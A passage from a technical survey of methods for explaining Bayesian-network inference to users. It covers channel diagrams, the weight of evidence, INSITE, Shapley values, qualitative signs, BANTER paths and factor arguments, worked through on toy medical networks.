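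These measures describe the network in general. *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) shows what happens in a particular case by drawing evidence flowing through channels. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) explains the construction. Evidence is measured by its weight, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable a finding is if the target is true than if it is false, multiplied here by 100. A channel connects each pair of neighbouring variables. Its width is the weight that would get through if the state of the variable at the near end were known for certain. The width of the band inside it is the weight that actually gets through.

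Suppose the X-ray is positive and the target is smoking. The channel from the X-ray to cancer is 65 units wide, and the band fills it because the X-ray result is known. The channel from cancer to smoking is 104 units wide, because knowing for certain that the patient has cancer would be strong evidence that the patient smokes. The band inside it is only 4 units wide, because cancer is still improbable after the positive X-ray. The picture shows why a good test for cancer provides almost no evidence about smoking.

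Almond and colleagues left out the arrowheads because they had noticed that explanations on directed graphs are often counter-intuitive. In the cancer network, evidence from the X-ray travels against the arrows to reach smoking, and to reach breathlessness it goes against one arrow and then along another. A reader who thought information only followed the arrows would conclude that the X-ray cannot affect anything, since no arrow leaves it. Clearer arrows would not help, because a reader following a diagnosis has to reason from effect to cause. In an online study by Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues, both arrows and tapered lines showed the direction from cause to effect well.

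The channel method has two drawbacks. It requires a single path between each finding and the target. The cancer network has this property, but many real networks do not, and the program must first merge variables, so the picture shows a different network. The colours can also confuse people who use more than one program. Almond and colleagues used blue for evidence in favour of a variable and red for evidence against it, whereas Elvira uses red for positive links.

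When several paths connect variables, it is risky to guess from the graph which ones a finding will change most. Champion and Elkan built a network of 67 variables from US census records and entered the finding that a person receives interest, dividends or rent. None of the three variables directly linked to this finding was among the 20% that changed most. Champion and Elkan suggested that effects can grow from link to link, or that small changes arriving by different routes can add up. For the measure they used, only the second explanation can be right, because a change cannot grow as it passes along a single chain.

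### One step at a time

Movement can also show the missing steps. One version by Almond and colleagues had balls moving in the direction of the evidence. In 1999 Zapata-Rivera, Neufeld and Greer sized each node by its probability and animated the change when evidence arrived. They also tried drawing shorter arrows for stronger influences and colouring each effect with a mix of its causes' colours.

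Nyberg and colleagues used animation for two things that a still picture handles badly. The first is overlapping paths. In one of their test networks, learning that someone used a sunscreen changes the probability of a fictitious skin condition directly, and also indirectly, because people who use the sunscreen are more likely to have visited a certain beach. A still picture colours both paths at once. The animation highlights the stronger path arrow by arrow, showing how the probabilities change along it, then does the same for the weaker path.

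The second is interaction between findings. For the earlier patient with the biopsy and a home in high pollution, the biopsy raised the probability of smoking from 30% to 83%, and the pollution then lowered it to 52%. A before-and-after display would mark the probability as increased, and a user might suppose that both findings had helped to raise it. A picture that changes one finding at a time makes the effect of each clear.

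Explaining away is clear only in that order. If the animation starts with the pollution, the probability of smoking stays at 30%, and then the biopsy raises it to 52%. Nothing goes down, so the viewer gets no hint of explaining away, even though both animations are accurate. Nyberg and colleagues dealt with this by showing what one finding contributes without the other, adding the other, and then showing what the first contributes now. They made these animations by hand for their experiment, following rules meant to let a program generate them later.

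### Are diagrams better than English?

One view is that much of the difficulty lies in English. People seem to have decent intuitions about cause and effect, and a quick sketch can show distinctions that are awkward to put into words. "Smoking caused the shadow on the X-ray" and "cancer caused the shadow on the X-ray" sound like competing explanations. In a diagram, smoking leads to cancer and cancer leads to the shadow, so both can be true. English also has no everyday word for a variable like cancer in this example, through which all of smoking's influence on the X-ray passes. On this view, giving such patterns short names and teaching people to use them would be more useful than translating every network into prose.

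This seems right about causes, but users mostly ask about evidence. Nyberg and colleagues cite research in which people had trouble with the rules that determine which findings can affect which variables, although the graph contains all the information those rules need. They also say that even experts cannot predict how evidence will spread through a long series of tables, or which of several paths will be stronger. In *Interactive Animated Visualizations of Probabilistic Models*, Taka (2023) observed that very little was known about whether such pictures help people understand the models.

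English also states conditions clearly. The sentence "Given the biopsy, learning that pollution is high lowers the probability that the patient smokes from 83% to 52%" includes the finding, the target, the size of the change and the circumstances in which it holds. The graph has no arrow between smoking and pollution, and a display of the final probabilities shows only the 52%.

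## Which findings moved the belief, and by how much?

A doctor who sees a 24% probability of lung cancer may only want to know which of the patient's three findings mattered most. A list with a number beside each finding would do, and it takes less room than a diagram. But researchers have proposed several ways to calculate these numbers, and for the same patient they can give different results for how much a finding contributed, and even for whether it contributed at all.

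### Weight of evidence

One of these numbers comes from wartime codebreaking. In 1941 Alan Turing was judging hypotheses by the factor by which each piece of evidence multiplied their odds. Turing's colleagues recorded the logarithms of these factors, so that they could add where they would otherwise have had to multiply. One of them, the statistician I. J. Good, later developed the theory. The *weight of evidence* that a finding E provides for a hypothesis H, the measure behind the channel diagrams of Almond and colleagues, is

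W(H : E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of the prior odds plus the weight equals the logarithm of the posterior odds.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good argued that a sensible measure must meet three conditions. It should depend only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis (for a juror, given guilt and given innocence), not on the prior. It should determine the posterior when combined with the prior. And weights should add. Only the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit. Good rejected the plain difference in probability because it would treat a rise from 50% to 75% as equal to a rise from 75% to certainty.

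Turing called the base-10 unit a *ban*. Good thought that a tenth of one, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, was about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. The weights below use natural logarithms, in which that smallest step is 0.23 and the positive X-ray weighs ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.50. (In the units of the channel diagrams, that is 65.)

Few readers think in logarithms, but a weight is easy to restate as a ratio. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a cough that is twice as common in people with flu as in healthy people. This gives the same information as the weight, and the equivalent for the X-ray is "4.5 times as common in people with cancer". The measure is still in use. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses it to assess other methods of ranking a model's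 inputs.

### The balance sheet

Because weights add, a program can set them out like accounts. For the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray, the sheet looks like this:

| Entry | Frequency with cancer | Frequency without cancer | Weight | Probability of cancer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior log odds | | | −4.44 | 1.2% |
| Smoker | 82.5% | 29.4% | +1.03 | 3.2% |
| Positive X-ray | 90% | 20% | +1.50 | 12.9% |
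| Breathless | 65% | 30% | +0.77 | 24.4% |
| Final log odds | | | −1.13 | 24.4% |

The rounded entries add up to −1.14, but the exact ones give −1.13. Log odds of −1.13 are odds of 0.32 to 1, which is a probability of 0.32/1.32, or 24%.

Findings can also weigh against cancer. A negative X-ray has a weight of −2.08, so it is stronger evidence against cancer than a positive one is for it. It would have left this patient with a 0.9% probability of cancer. In 1984 Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed listing the evidence for a diagnosis on one side of the sheet and the evidence against it on the other. GLADYS, a Glasgow program for diagnosing dyspepsia, printed such a table.

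The weights on this sheet add without correction because the three findings are independent of one another once we know whether the patient has cancer. So the X-ray has a weight of 1.50 whether the patient is a smoker, a non-smoker or someone the doctor knows nothing else about, and the doctor can enter the findings in any order.

Evidence of the same weight can change a probability by very different amounts. If the X-ray is entered first, it raises the probability of cancer by 3.9 percentage points, from 1.2% to 5.0%. If it is entered last, when the patient is already known to be a breathless smoker, it raises the probability by 17.7 points, from 6.7% to 24.4%. The X-ray is equally strong evidence in both cases, but a probability near zero has to be multiplied by a large factor to rise by many points.

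### When the weights do not add

Now suppose the only findings are that the patient smokes and lives where pollution is high. Smoking alone has a weight of 1.03, and high pollution alone has a weight of 0.93. Adding both to the prior gives log odds of −2.48, or a cancer probability of 7.7%. The network gives 5.0%, because the two findings together have a weight of only 1.50.

Explaining away causes the discrepancy. About 25% of cancer patients live in heavy pollution, compared with 10% of people without cancer, and the weight of 0.93 reflects that difference. Among smokers, however, only 16% of those with cancer live in heavy pollution, compared with 10% of those without. Once the doctor knows that the patient smokes, high pollution is much weaker evidence of cancer.

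The general rule, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out, is that each new finding must be weighed in the light of those already entered:

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ given E₁)

This always produces the correct total, but the split depends on the order:

| Order of entry | Smoking | High pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.50 |
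| Pollution first | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.50 |

How important a finding appears can depend on the order in which the findings are entered. Smoking appears more than twice as important as pollution when it is entered first, but less important when pollution is entered first. Lacave and Díez warn that the balance sheet of Almond and colleagues depends on order in this way, so two doctors who enter the same facts in a different order can get different explanations of the same probability. Good's advice to people weighing evidence for themselves was to imagine that it had arrived in some other order.

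Adding the separate weights can also give too low a probability. In the altered network, where smoking and pollution do little harm separately but a lot together, the separate weights are 0.89 and 1.78, which add up to 2.67, while the joint weight is 2.93. The sum would give a cancer probability of 3.9%, when the true figure is again 5.0%.

Whether findings seem to interact also depends on the scale. In the original network, smoking and pollution interact when their effects are measured in weights, but hardly interact in percentage points. Smoking adds 2.0 points if entered first and 2.1 if entered second, and pollution adds 1.7 or 1.8. The weights of smoking and the X-ray add exactly, but their effects in percentage points depend heavily on which is entered first.

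### Comparing two diseases

PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, avoided giving credit for a whole diagnosis. The pathologist picked two diseases, or two groups of diseases, and a feature of the tissue. For each value v that the feature could take, the program drew a bar proportional to

log [P(v | disease 1, e) / P(v | disease 2, e)]

where e stands for the evidence already entered. The bars therefore show which disease each possible result would favour, and how strongly, even before the pathologist has looked. Dependence on earlier findings does no harm here, because someone deciding what to examine next wants to know how much it would add to what is already known.

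A reader can mistake a comparison of two diseases for support for one of them. Good treated the weight of evidence for one hypothesis against another as shorthand for the weight assuming that one of the two is true. Suppose a feature appears in 80% of patients with disease A, 8% of those with B and 80% of those with C. The bar for A against B is long because the feature multiplies those odds by ten, but the feature leaves the odds of A against C unchanged. If C is the most likely disease, a pathologist who looks only at the first bar may become too confident in A.

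An earlier system, NESTOR, offered a partial solution. According to Šutovský, users could compare two hypotheses with its "compare" command, or one hypothesis against all its rivals with its "critique" command.

### Leaving a finding out

Another approach is to remove a finding and see how much the conclusion changes. INSITE, a program that explains the output of any Bayesian network, does this and also traces the chains of variables through which a finding acts. Suermondt and Cooper (2022), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s, expected people to use it when a result surprised them, for instance because there might be too many findings to weigh mentally or because some might conflict.

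INSITE measures the change by cross-entropy. If E is all the evidence and F is the part left out, the cost of omitting F is

Σ P(d | E) × log [P(d | E) / P(d | E without F)]

with one term for each value d of the target. The cost is zero if the omission changes nothing. Without the X-ray, the probability of cancer for the breathless smoker falls from 24.4% to 6.7%, so the cost is 0.244 × ln(0.244/0.067) + 0.756 × ln(0.756/0.933) = 0.156. Omitting the smoking costs 0.081 and omitting the breathlessness 0.048.

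The program then applies a threshold. A set of findings is *sufficient* if omitting all the others changes the belief by no more than the threshold, and *explanatory* if omitting the set changes the belief by more than the threshold. A finding is *crucial* if it belongs to every set that is both sufficient and explanatory. With a threshold of 0.05, smoking and the X-ray are crucial, and INSITE could leave out the breathlessness.

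That shortens the explanation, but without the breathlessness the probability is only 13%, below the 20% at which the doctor in the earlier example orders a biopsy. INSITE's threshold limits how much the probabilities change, but it doesn't depend on the probability at which the doctor would act.

Cross-entropy also doesn't show the direction of a change, so INSITE checks separately whether each finding moves the probability in the same direction as the evidence as a whole. For example, a breathless non-smoker with a positive X-ray has a 2.8% probability of cancer. The three findings together raised it from 1.2%, but it would be 10.3% without the non-smoking, so the non-smoking conflicts with the other two. Omitting the non-smoking alone gives a cross-entropy of 0.042, while omitting all three findings gives only 0.008, because their effects largely cancel out.

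Chajewska and Draper objected to cross-entropy in 1998, partly because it ignores where the probability started. They proposed measuring how much of the change from prior to posterior a set of findings reproduces, as a fraction. For the breathless smoker, smoking and the X-ray together reproduce 51% of the change in percentage points, or 79% on a logarithmic scale. A fraction is easier to interpret than a cross-entropy of 0.048, but here too the choice of scale makes a large difference. According to Šutovský, Chajewska and Draper did not try their measures on users.

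### Two copies of the same finding

A worse problem with omitting one finding at a time is that it can hide the strongest evidence when another finding repeats it. Suppose the patient's file contains the radiologist's report of a positive X-ray and a letter that merely repeats it. The network correctly treats the letter as a copy, so the probability of cancer is still 24.4%. If INSITE omits either document, the probability doesn't change, because the other contains the same information. A list of findings based on how much each omission changes the probability would therefore leave out the X-ray altogether, although it is the strongest evidence in the file.

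To check for this, INSITE tests the findings one at a time and then removes all the apparently unimportant ones together. Here, removing both the report and the letter moves the belief by 0.156, which shows that the list is unreliable. To find the right list, INSITE has to test every subset of the findings. The number of subsets doubles with each new finding, reaching about a million with 20 findings. INSITE estimates how long this would take, and tests findings singly if it would take too long.

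BANTER, a later program based on INSITE, enters findings one at a time instead of removing them, which produces the opposite error. The report alone raises the probability from 1.2% to 5.0%, and so does the letter. A reader who treated them as separate evidence and added both weights would get 59% for this patient. Yap, Tan and Pang say in *Explaining Inferences in Bayesian Networks* that neither program can detect findings that interact. That is too harsh on INSITE when there are only a few findings, but fair when there are many.

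### Given everything else

Nyberg and colleagues also compare the target's probability with and without each finding, keeping all the other findings in place, but they report the change in percentage points. The result doesn't depend on the order of the findings, because the method treats each one as if it came last. For the breathless smoker, the X-ray contributes 17.7 points, smoking 14.1 and breathlessness 11.4.

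Each figure is the amount the probability would change if that finding turned out to be wrong and the doctor removed it. The figures add up to 43 points, although the evidence raised the probability by only 23, because each one includes the boost that finding gives to the other two. They therefore can't be read as shares of the total.

The gap can be larger in practice. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure for QCancer, a British tool for predicting cancer risk. The measure resets each of the patient's features to a healthy person's value instead of deleting it. For one fictitious patient, the explanation listed difficulty swallowing as increasing the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%, along with other effects. All the listed effects sum to about 108 percentage points, but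 the patient's entire risk was 31.9%.

Reporting only a finding's contribution "given everything else" would miss the duplicated X-ray, just as INSITE's one-at-a-time test does. Nyberg and colleagues therefore describe important interactions separately, in the same three steps as their animations. For the letter, the explanation would be roughly: "Without the radiologist's report, the letter would raise the probability of cancer from 6.7% to 24.4%. The report already raises it that far. Given the report, the letter adds nothing." This is clear and complete, but someone has to work out which findings interact. With 20 findings, there are 190 pairs to check, as well as any larger groups. Nyberg and colleagues say their system suits only small networks.

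### Averaging over every order

If the credit depends on the order, one can also calculate it for every possible order and take the average. The result is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the findings, and the winnings are the change in the target's probability. For the breathless smoker there are six possible orders:

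| When smoking is entered | Number of orders | Points added by smoking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.0 |
| After breathlessness only | 1 | 4.2 |
| After the X-ray only | 1 | 7.9 |
| Last | 2 | 14.1 |

The average is 7.4 points. The same calculation gives 10.1 for the X-ray and 5.7 for breathlessness, and the three values add up to the full rise of 23.2 points.

Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, list the four conditions that only this average satisfies. The values add up to the total. Two findings get equal credit if they make the same difference as each other in every combination. A finding that never makes any difference gets no credit. If two games are added together, each finding's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games.

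| Finding | Weight of evidence | INSITE's cost of omission | Points given everything else | Shapley value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 1.03 | 0.081 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Positive X-ray | 1.50 | 0.156 | 17.7 | 10.1 |
| Breathless | 0.77 | 0.048 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Sum of the three | 3.31 | 0.285 | 43.2 | 23.2 |
| Effect of all three together | 3.31 | 0.539 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

For this patient, all four measures rank the findings in the same order. Shapley values suit a reader who wants to divide up the total change, but the 7.4 points they assign to smoking do not correspond to any change that could occur in the patient's probability. Removing smoking from the findings would lower the probability by 14.1 points, and learning about smoking first would have raised it by 2.0 points.

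The duplicated X-ray also distorts Shapley values. The letter contained no new information and left the probability of cancer unchanged, but it altered the credit given to every finding. With both the report and the letter in the file, each gets 3.9 points, while smoking rises to 8.7 and breathlessness to 6.7. The X-ray was the most important finding, but its two copies are now at the bottom of the list. Together they get 7.8 points, compared with 10.1 for the X-ray before.

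Companeetz and colleagues attribute the equal credit that copies receive to the condition about equal treatment. They study a variant, the *asymmetric* Shapley value, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The radiologist's report would then always come before the letter and get all the credit. But smoking would also come before the X-ray and the breathlessness in every order, which cuts smoking's value from 7.4 points to 2.0. That may suit someone who wants to follow events as they happened, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know how much the diagnosis depends on the patient's smoking. The variant also makes sense only where the network's arrows are causal.

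Comparing two findings' Shapley values is not enough to tell whether one makes the other redundant. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a variable that makes another irrelevant to the target gets the larger value. But a larger value does not imply redundancy, because two direct causes of the target can have different values even though neither makes the other irrelevant.

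Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because ten findings can come in 3.6 million orders. Grouping the orders by which findings came earlier reduces the work to about a thousand subsets, but this number still doubles with each new finding. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Rigorous Explanation of Inference on Probabilistic Graphical Models*, speed up the calculation for a related kind of network by reusing earlier results. The calculation is easy if the findings are independent once the target is known, because a suitable score then splits into a constant and a separate contribution from each finding. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) uses this property. In the lung cancer example, with log odds as the score, averaging over the orders gives the same weights as the balance sheet.

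Readers may not realise which of these quantities they are looking at. Rago and colleagues showed members of the public and medical students both Shapley values and the reset-to-healthy figures for QCancer, with a note on how to read them, and asked which of four descriptions fitted the percentages. One of the wrong answers was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". Both groups chose the right description of the Shapley values about as often as chance would predict, and only the medical students clearly beat chance with the reset-to-healthy figures. Readers could be confused in the same way by a bare "17.7 points" beside the X-ray, but "without the X-ray, the probability of cancer would be 6.7% instead of 24.4%" is hard to mistake for a share of the total.

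## By what route did the evidence reach the conclusion?

A list of contributions doesn't show how a finding is connected to the conclusion. Suppose a network for abdominal pain raises the probability of gallstones because the patient's abdominal muscles are tense. A doctor who sees only the size of the increase may wonder what muscles have to do with gallstones. Gallstones can inflame the gallbladder, and the inflammation makes the muscles tense. A chain of linked variables like this one, through which a finding affects the target, is called a *path*. A single path is easy to describe, but explanation is harder when several paths lead from the same finding to the target, or when a finding's effect along one path depends on another finding.

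### Multiplying signs

The simplest methods drop the numbers and follow only the direction of each change. They build on Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, in which signs replace the probability tables. Elvira shows these signs by colouring positive arrows red and negative ones blue. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of a finding's effect on a variable further along it, so two negative steps make a positive effect.

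Henrion and Druzdzel turned each step of the reasoning into a sentence. In one example, Harry is sneezing and has noticed small paw-prints, and then he hears a small dog bark next door. Should he now suspect a cold more or less than before?

| Step | Kind of inference | Sign of step | Sign so far | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking to dog | diagnostic | + | + | The barking is evidence of a dog. |
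| Dog to cat | intercausal | − | − | A dog would account for the paw-prints, so a cat is less probable. |
| Cat to allergy | predictive | + | − | With a cat less probable, so is an allergy. |
| Allergy to cold | intercausal | − | + | An allergy now accounts less well for the sneezing, so a cold is more probable. |

The barking therefore makes a cold more probable. Most of the people who thought aloud about Harry reached the same answer, some of them by steps like these.

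Every arrow in this network is positive, so the program has to derive the two negative signs from the tables for paw-prints and sneezing, using the condition for explaining away.

The signs also don't show how large each effect is. With the probabilities in Henrion and Druzdzel's network, the sneezing puts the probability of a cold at 52%, the paw-prints lower it to 27%, and the barking raises it to 45%. The barking undoes most of the effect of the paw-prints, but the four sentences would be the same if it had undone hardly any.

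Fixed sentences can also mislead by overstating an inference. Lacave and Díez give the pattern for intercausal steps as "as A explains C, there is no evidence for B", which is too strong. For the patient with the positive biopsy and a home in heavy pollution, the pollution lowers the probability of smoking from 83% to 52%, still well above the 30% for people in general, so the cancer remains evidence of smoking, though weaker.

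### When two paths disagree

Henrion and Druzdzel's first version worked only in networks with a single path between any two variables. They later extended it to other networks, in which the program must also add signs where paths meet. Two positive effects add up to a positive one, but a positive and a negative add up to "unknown".

In a small network about a lawn, clouds make rain more likely. They also make it less likely that the sprinkler is on, because people water their gardens on clear days. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. The path from clouds to wet grass through rain has the sign + × + = +, and the path through the sprinkler has the sign − × + = −. These signs conflict, so the overall effect of clouds on the probability of wet grass is "unknown".

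Suppose half of all days are cloudy, and that the grass is wet with a probability of 99% if there is both rain and a running sprinkler, 90% if there is only one of them, and zero if there is neither. The other numbers are as follows:

| | Cloudy day | Clear day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Sprinkler on | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Wet grass | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Here clouds make wet grass more probable. But if it rained on only 30% of cloudy days, the grass would be wet on 34% of them, and clouds would make wet grass less probable. All four signs are the same in both cases. "Unknown" is therefore the correct answer for anyone who has only the signs, but it is a poor explanation of a network that has computed 75%. Any variable that depends on the wet grass, such as a slippery path, becomes "unknown" too. Lacave and Díez say this happens very often.

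Silja Renooij and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to mark each influence as strong or weak and let a strong influence override a weak one that opposes it. If the path through rain is strong and the path through the sprinkler is weak, the answer becomes "more probable". Two opposing influences of the same strength still give "unknown". Influence also weakens along a path. If each of two successive links can change a probability by 60 percentage points, together they can change it by only 36, less than a single link of 40 points.

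The other remedy is to find the variable where the conflict arises, here the wet grass, and state what the answer depends on. For the slippery path, the explanation would be, "Clouds make it more probable that the path is slippery if their effect through rain outweighs their effect through the sprinkler." The reader would still need to compare the two effects to settle the question.

### Cutting a link

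INSITE, the program that measures a finding's importance by leaving it out, tests paths in much the same way, by deleting an arrow and measuring the effect on the conclusion. Suermondt and Cooper meant this for users who did not know how the findings were connected to the result.

According to Šutovský, INSITE first uses the graph to discard variables that cannot affect the answer, and lists the chains from the important findings to the target. It then drops any chain containing a variable whose probability has hardly changed, since little evidence can have passed through it. It makes an exception when the variable is a shared effect of two causes and there is evidence for it, because that evidence can link the causes even if the effect's own probability has barely moved.

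Next, INSITE deletes the arrows in the remaining chains one at a time and recomputes the target's probability. If deleting an arrow moves the probability in the same direction as removing the evidence would, the chains through that arrow agree with the result. If it moves the probability the other way, they conflict with the result. For example, the probability of wet grass is 65% without any evidence and 75% on a cloudy day. Deleting the arrow from clouds to rain, so that rain keeps its overall frequency of 50%, lowers the probability of wet grass from 75% to 50%. Deleting the arrow from clouds to the sprinkler instead raises it to 80%. So the path through rain supports the conclusion and the path through the sprinkler opposes it, which the signs alone could not establish.

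INSITE also applies a size test, counting a chain as consistent with the result only if deleting the arrow changes the belief no more than removing all the evidence does. The path through rain fails this test, because deleting its arrow lowers the belief by 25 points and removing the evidence lowers it by only 10. The failure is a useful warning that something else is offsetting the path's effect.

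INSITE highlights the chains that agree with the result and shades those that conflict with it. The method works regardless of how the network computes its probabilities. However, deleting an arrow to block evidence also changes the model, and if this noticeably changes the target's prior, the comparison is hard to interpret. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables and arrows, although INSITE ran in a reasonable time on ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia.

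### The weakest link

*BANTER* (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997) adapted INSITE for teaching medical students. In one example, a 41-year-old woman has abdominal pain and tense abdominal muscles (guarding). BANTER reports that the probability of gallstones was 12.8% before any evidence, that guarding alone would raise it to 17.5% and her age alone to 17.2%, and that all the evidence raises it to 22.7%. It then prints the path for each important finding. The path for guarding is "GUARDING is caused by CHOLECYSTITIS, which is caused by GALLSTONES", where cholecystitis is inflammation of the gallbladder.

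A student could easily take that sentence as a diagnosis, although the patient probably does not have gallstones. The wording comes from a file in which the developer writes one phrase for each direction of each arrow. Each phrase describes how the variables are related in general, so it is the same whether the probability of gallstones is 2% or 98%.

Many paths can connect a finding to a disease, so BANTER shows about five for each finding. It chooses the strongest paths and, if several are equally strong, takes the shortest. A path's strength is the smallest change that the finding causes in any variable along it. Lacave and Díez describe this change as a difference in probability, but in the 1997 paper it is a sum of logarithms of ratios, which gives more weight to changes in the probability of rare events.

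With either measure, the weakest link is a poor guide when paths have opposite effects. On a cloudy day, the probability of rain rises by 30 points, the probability that the sprinkler is on falls by 20, and the probability of wet grass rises by 10. Wet grass changes least on both paths, so both have a strength of 10 points. These strengths don't show that one path raised the probability of wet grass and the other lowered it. If the two effects had cancelled out exactly, both paths would have had a strength of zero, and BANTER would have treated them as unimportant. The change in a variable combines the effects of everything that reaches it, so it can't measure the strength of one path.

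Haddawy and colleagues pointed out another weakness in BANTER themselves. It measures the importance of each finding with all the others removed, but looks for paths with all of them in place, so it can measure an effect and then find no path to explain it. Suppose the target is smoking, and the patient has a positive X-ray and a positive biopsy. By itself, the X-ray raises the probability of smoking from 30% to 32%. But once the biopsy has established that the patient has cancer, the X-ray has no further bearing on smoking, so BANTER would find no path between them. Haddawy and colleagues expected such cases to be very rare in practice, because observable variables usually lie at the edges of a network.

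### From paths to arguments

A path starts from one finding, but some conclusions need several findings together. Timmer and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by turning the network into arguments, in which each step leads from one or more premises to a conclusion. Their method first works backwards from the target to build a *support graph*, which shows how other variables could bear on it. When the user enters findings, the method uses the graph to build the arguments. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, objected that when a step has several premises, this method does not separate their effects. A reader would learn that smoking and a positive X-ray support a diagnosis of lung cancer, but not which of them supports it more strongly.

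Sevilla's alternative is the *factor argument*. It uses a factor graph, a version of the network that has a node for each variable and each probability table, and links each table to the variables in it. A factor argument is a part of this graph that starts at one or more findings, alternates between tables and variables, and ends at the target. It may branch and rejoin, but it may not go in a circle.

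To calculate the effect of an argument, one works from the findings to the target, one table at a time. The effect on the next variable, Y, is

Σ (table × effects so far on the argument's other variables in this table) / Σ (table)

where both sums run over every variable in the table except Y. The result is a number for each value of Y, and only the ratios between these numbers matter. If several tables in the argument lead to Y, one multiplies their effects. The formula imitates message passing, an algorithm that computes posteriors by passing lists of numbers between neighbouring nodes. The division is there to remove whatever the table would imply without any evidence.

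For a positive X-ray in the cancer network, the top line is 0.90 for cancer and 0.20 for no cancer, and the bottom line is 1 for both. The argument therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5, exactly as the weight of evidence does. The *strength* of an argument is the logarithm of this factor, here 1.50. (If the target has more than two values, the strength compares the effect on the chosen value with the average effect on the others.)

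The result for smoking is less accurate. The formula gives a factor of 1.6, but smoking actually multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.8. This is because the sums weight every row of the table equally, as if half of all people smoked and half lived in heavy pollution. In the network, only 30% smoke and 10% live in heavy pollution. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* that the definition is "purely heuristic".

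### Which arguments can stand alone?

Sevilla's main advance was a test for whether a program can present two arguments separately. The test multiplies their separate effects and compares the product with the effect of the two arguments joined into one. If the two values are close, the reader can consider one argument at a time without being misled. Otherwise, the program must present them as a single argument.

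Suppose a device works only if two switches are both on, and each switch is independently on half the time. The probability that the device works is 25%. Learning that one switch is on multiplies the odds by three, which raises the probability to 50%. If the program presented the two switches as separate arguments, the reader would multiply by three twice and get 75%. But with both switches on, the device is certain to work, so the switches belong in one argument.

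Few arguments are perfectly independent, so the program allows a difference up to a threshold, measured in log odds. Sevilla used 0.5 in several examples. But the test uses the approximate effects, so it can also underestimate how much two findings interact. For smoking and high pollution in the cancer network, the test gives a difference of 0.10, while the true difference, calculated from the weights of evidence, is 0.46.

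To build an explanation, the program finds every path from a finding to the target and tries combining them. It keeps the combinations that it cannot split into nearly independent parts, discards any combination contained in a larger one, and ranks the rest by strength. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so for larger networks the program limits path length and the number of paths it combines. Sevilla and colleagues found that combining more than two paths took much longer and was no more accurate. Even with that limit, they recommend the method only for networks of around 20 variables.

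### An explanation for the ASIA network

ASIA is an eight-variable teaching network about lung disease. It contains a variable for "tuberculosis or lung cancer", on which the X-ray result depends. Suppose the patient has an abnormal X-ray and bronchitis but no tuberculosis, and the target is lung cancer. Sevilla's program produces two arguments:

| Argument | Findings | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis | The X-ray is evidence of a lung disease (strong). A lung disease without tuberculosis is evidence of lung cancer (strong). |
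| 2 | Bronchitis | Bronchitis is evidence that the patient smokes (moderate). Smoking causes lung cancer (weak). |

The program put the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis in one argument because they depend on each other. Ruling out tuberculosis matters much more when there is an abnormal X-ray to explain. Bronchitis affects the probability of cancer by a different route, so it gets its own argument. An optional contrastive version makes the interaction explicit by stating that a lung disease usually means cancer, and that this is more certain because the patient does not have tuberculosis.

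The first argument has a strength of 2.98, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by about 20. The second multiplies them by about 1.3. With the network's usual probabilities, the prior for lung cancer is 5.5%. Multiplying its odds by both factors raises the probability to 60%, which is also the exact posterior. The equal weighting causes no error here because half the people in this network smoke.

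The wording is less reliable than the numbers. In the 2024 version, "strongly" covers strengths from 1 to 10, so it can describe evidence that multiplies the odds by 3 or by 20,000. These words also describe how much the evidence changes a belief, not the resulting probability. The program can print a short version of the first argument, stating that because of the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis, "we infer that the patient has lung cancer (strong inference)". Given those two findings, the probability of cancer is 53%. A doctor who read only that sentence would probably assume a much higher probability.

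### Rebuilding the answer from the explanation

Because every argument has a number, anyone can test whether the arguments add up to the network's conclusion. One multiplies the prior odds by the effects of all the arguments and compares the result with the posterior. ASIA passes in the case above. For the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray, the arguments give a 16% probability of cancer, and the network gives 24%. The shortfall comes entirely from the factor of 1.6 for smoking. (Researchers now test descriptions of a neural network's activations in a similar way, by trying to rebuild the activations from the text.)

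Sevilla ran this check on 200 random queries in ASIA and 200 in ALARM. For comparison, Sevilla measured the error from ignoring the evidence and always answering with the prior.

| Network | Error measure | Using the arguments | Ignoring the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | mean, percentage points | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| ASIA | median, percentage points | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| ASIA | mean, log odds | 1.28 | 1.49 |
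| ALARM | mean, percentage points | 8.6 | 22.4 |
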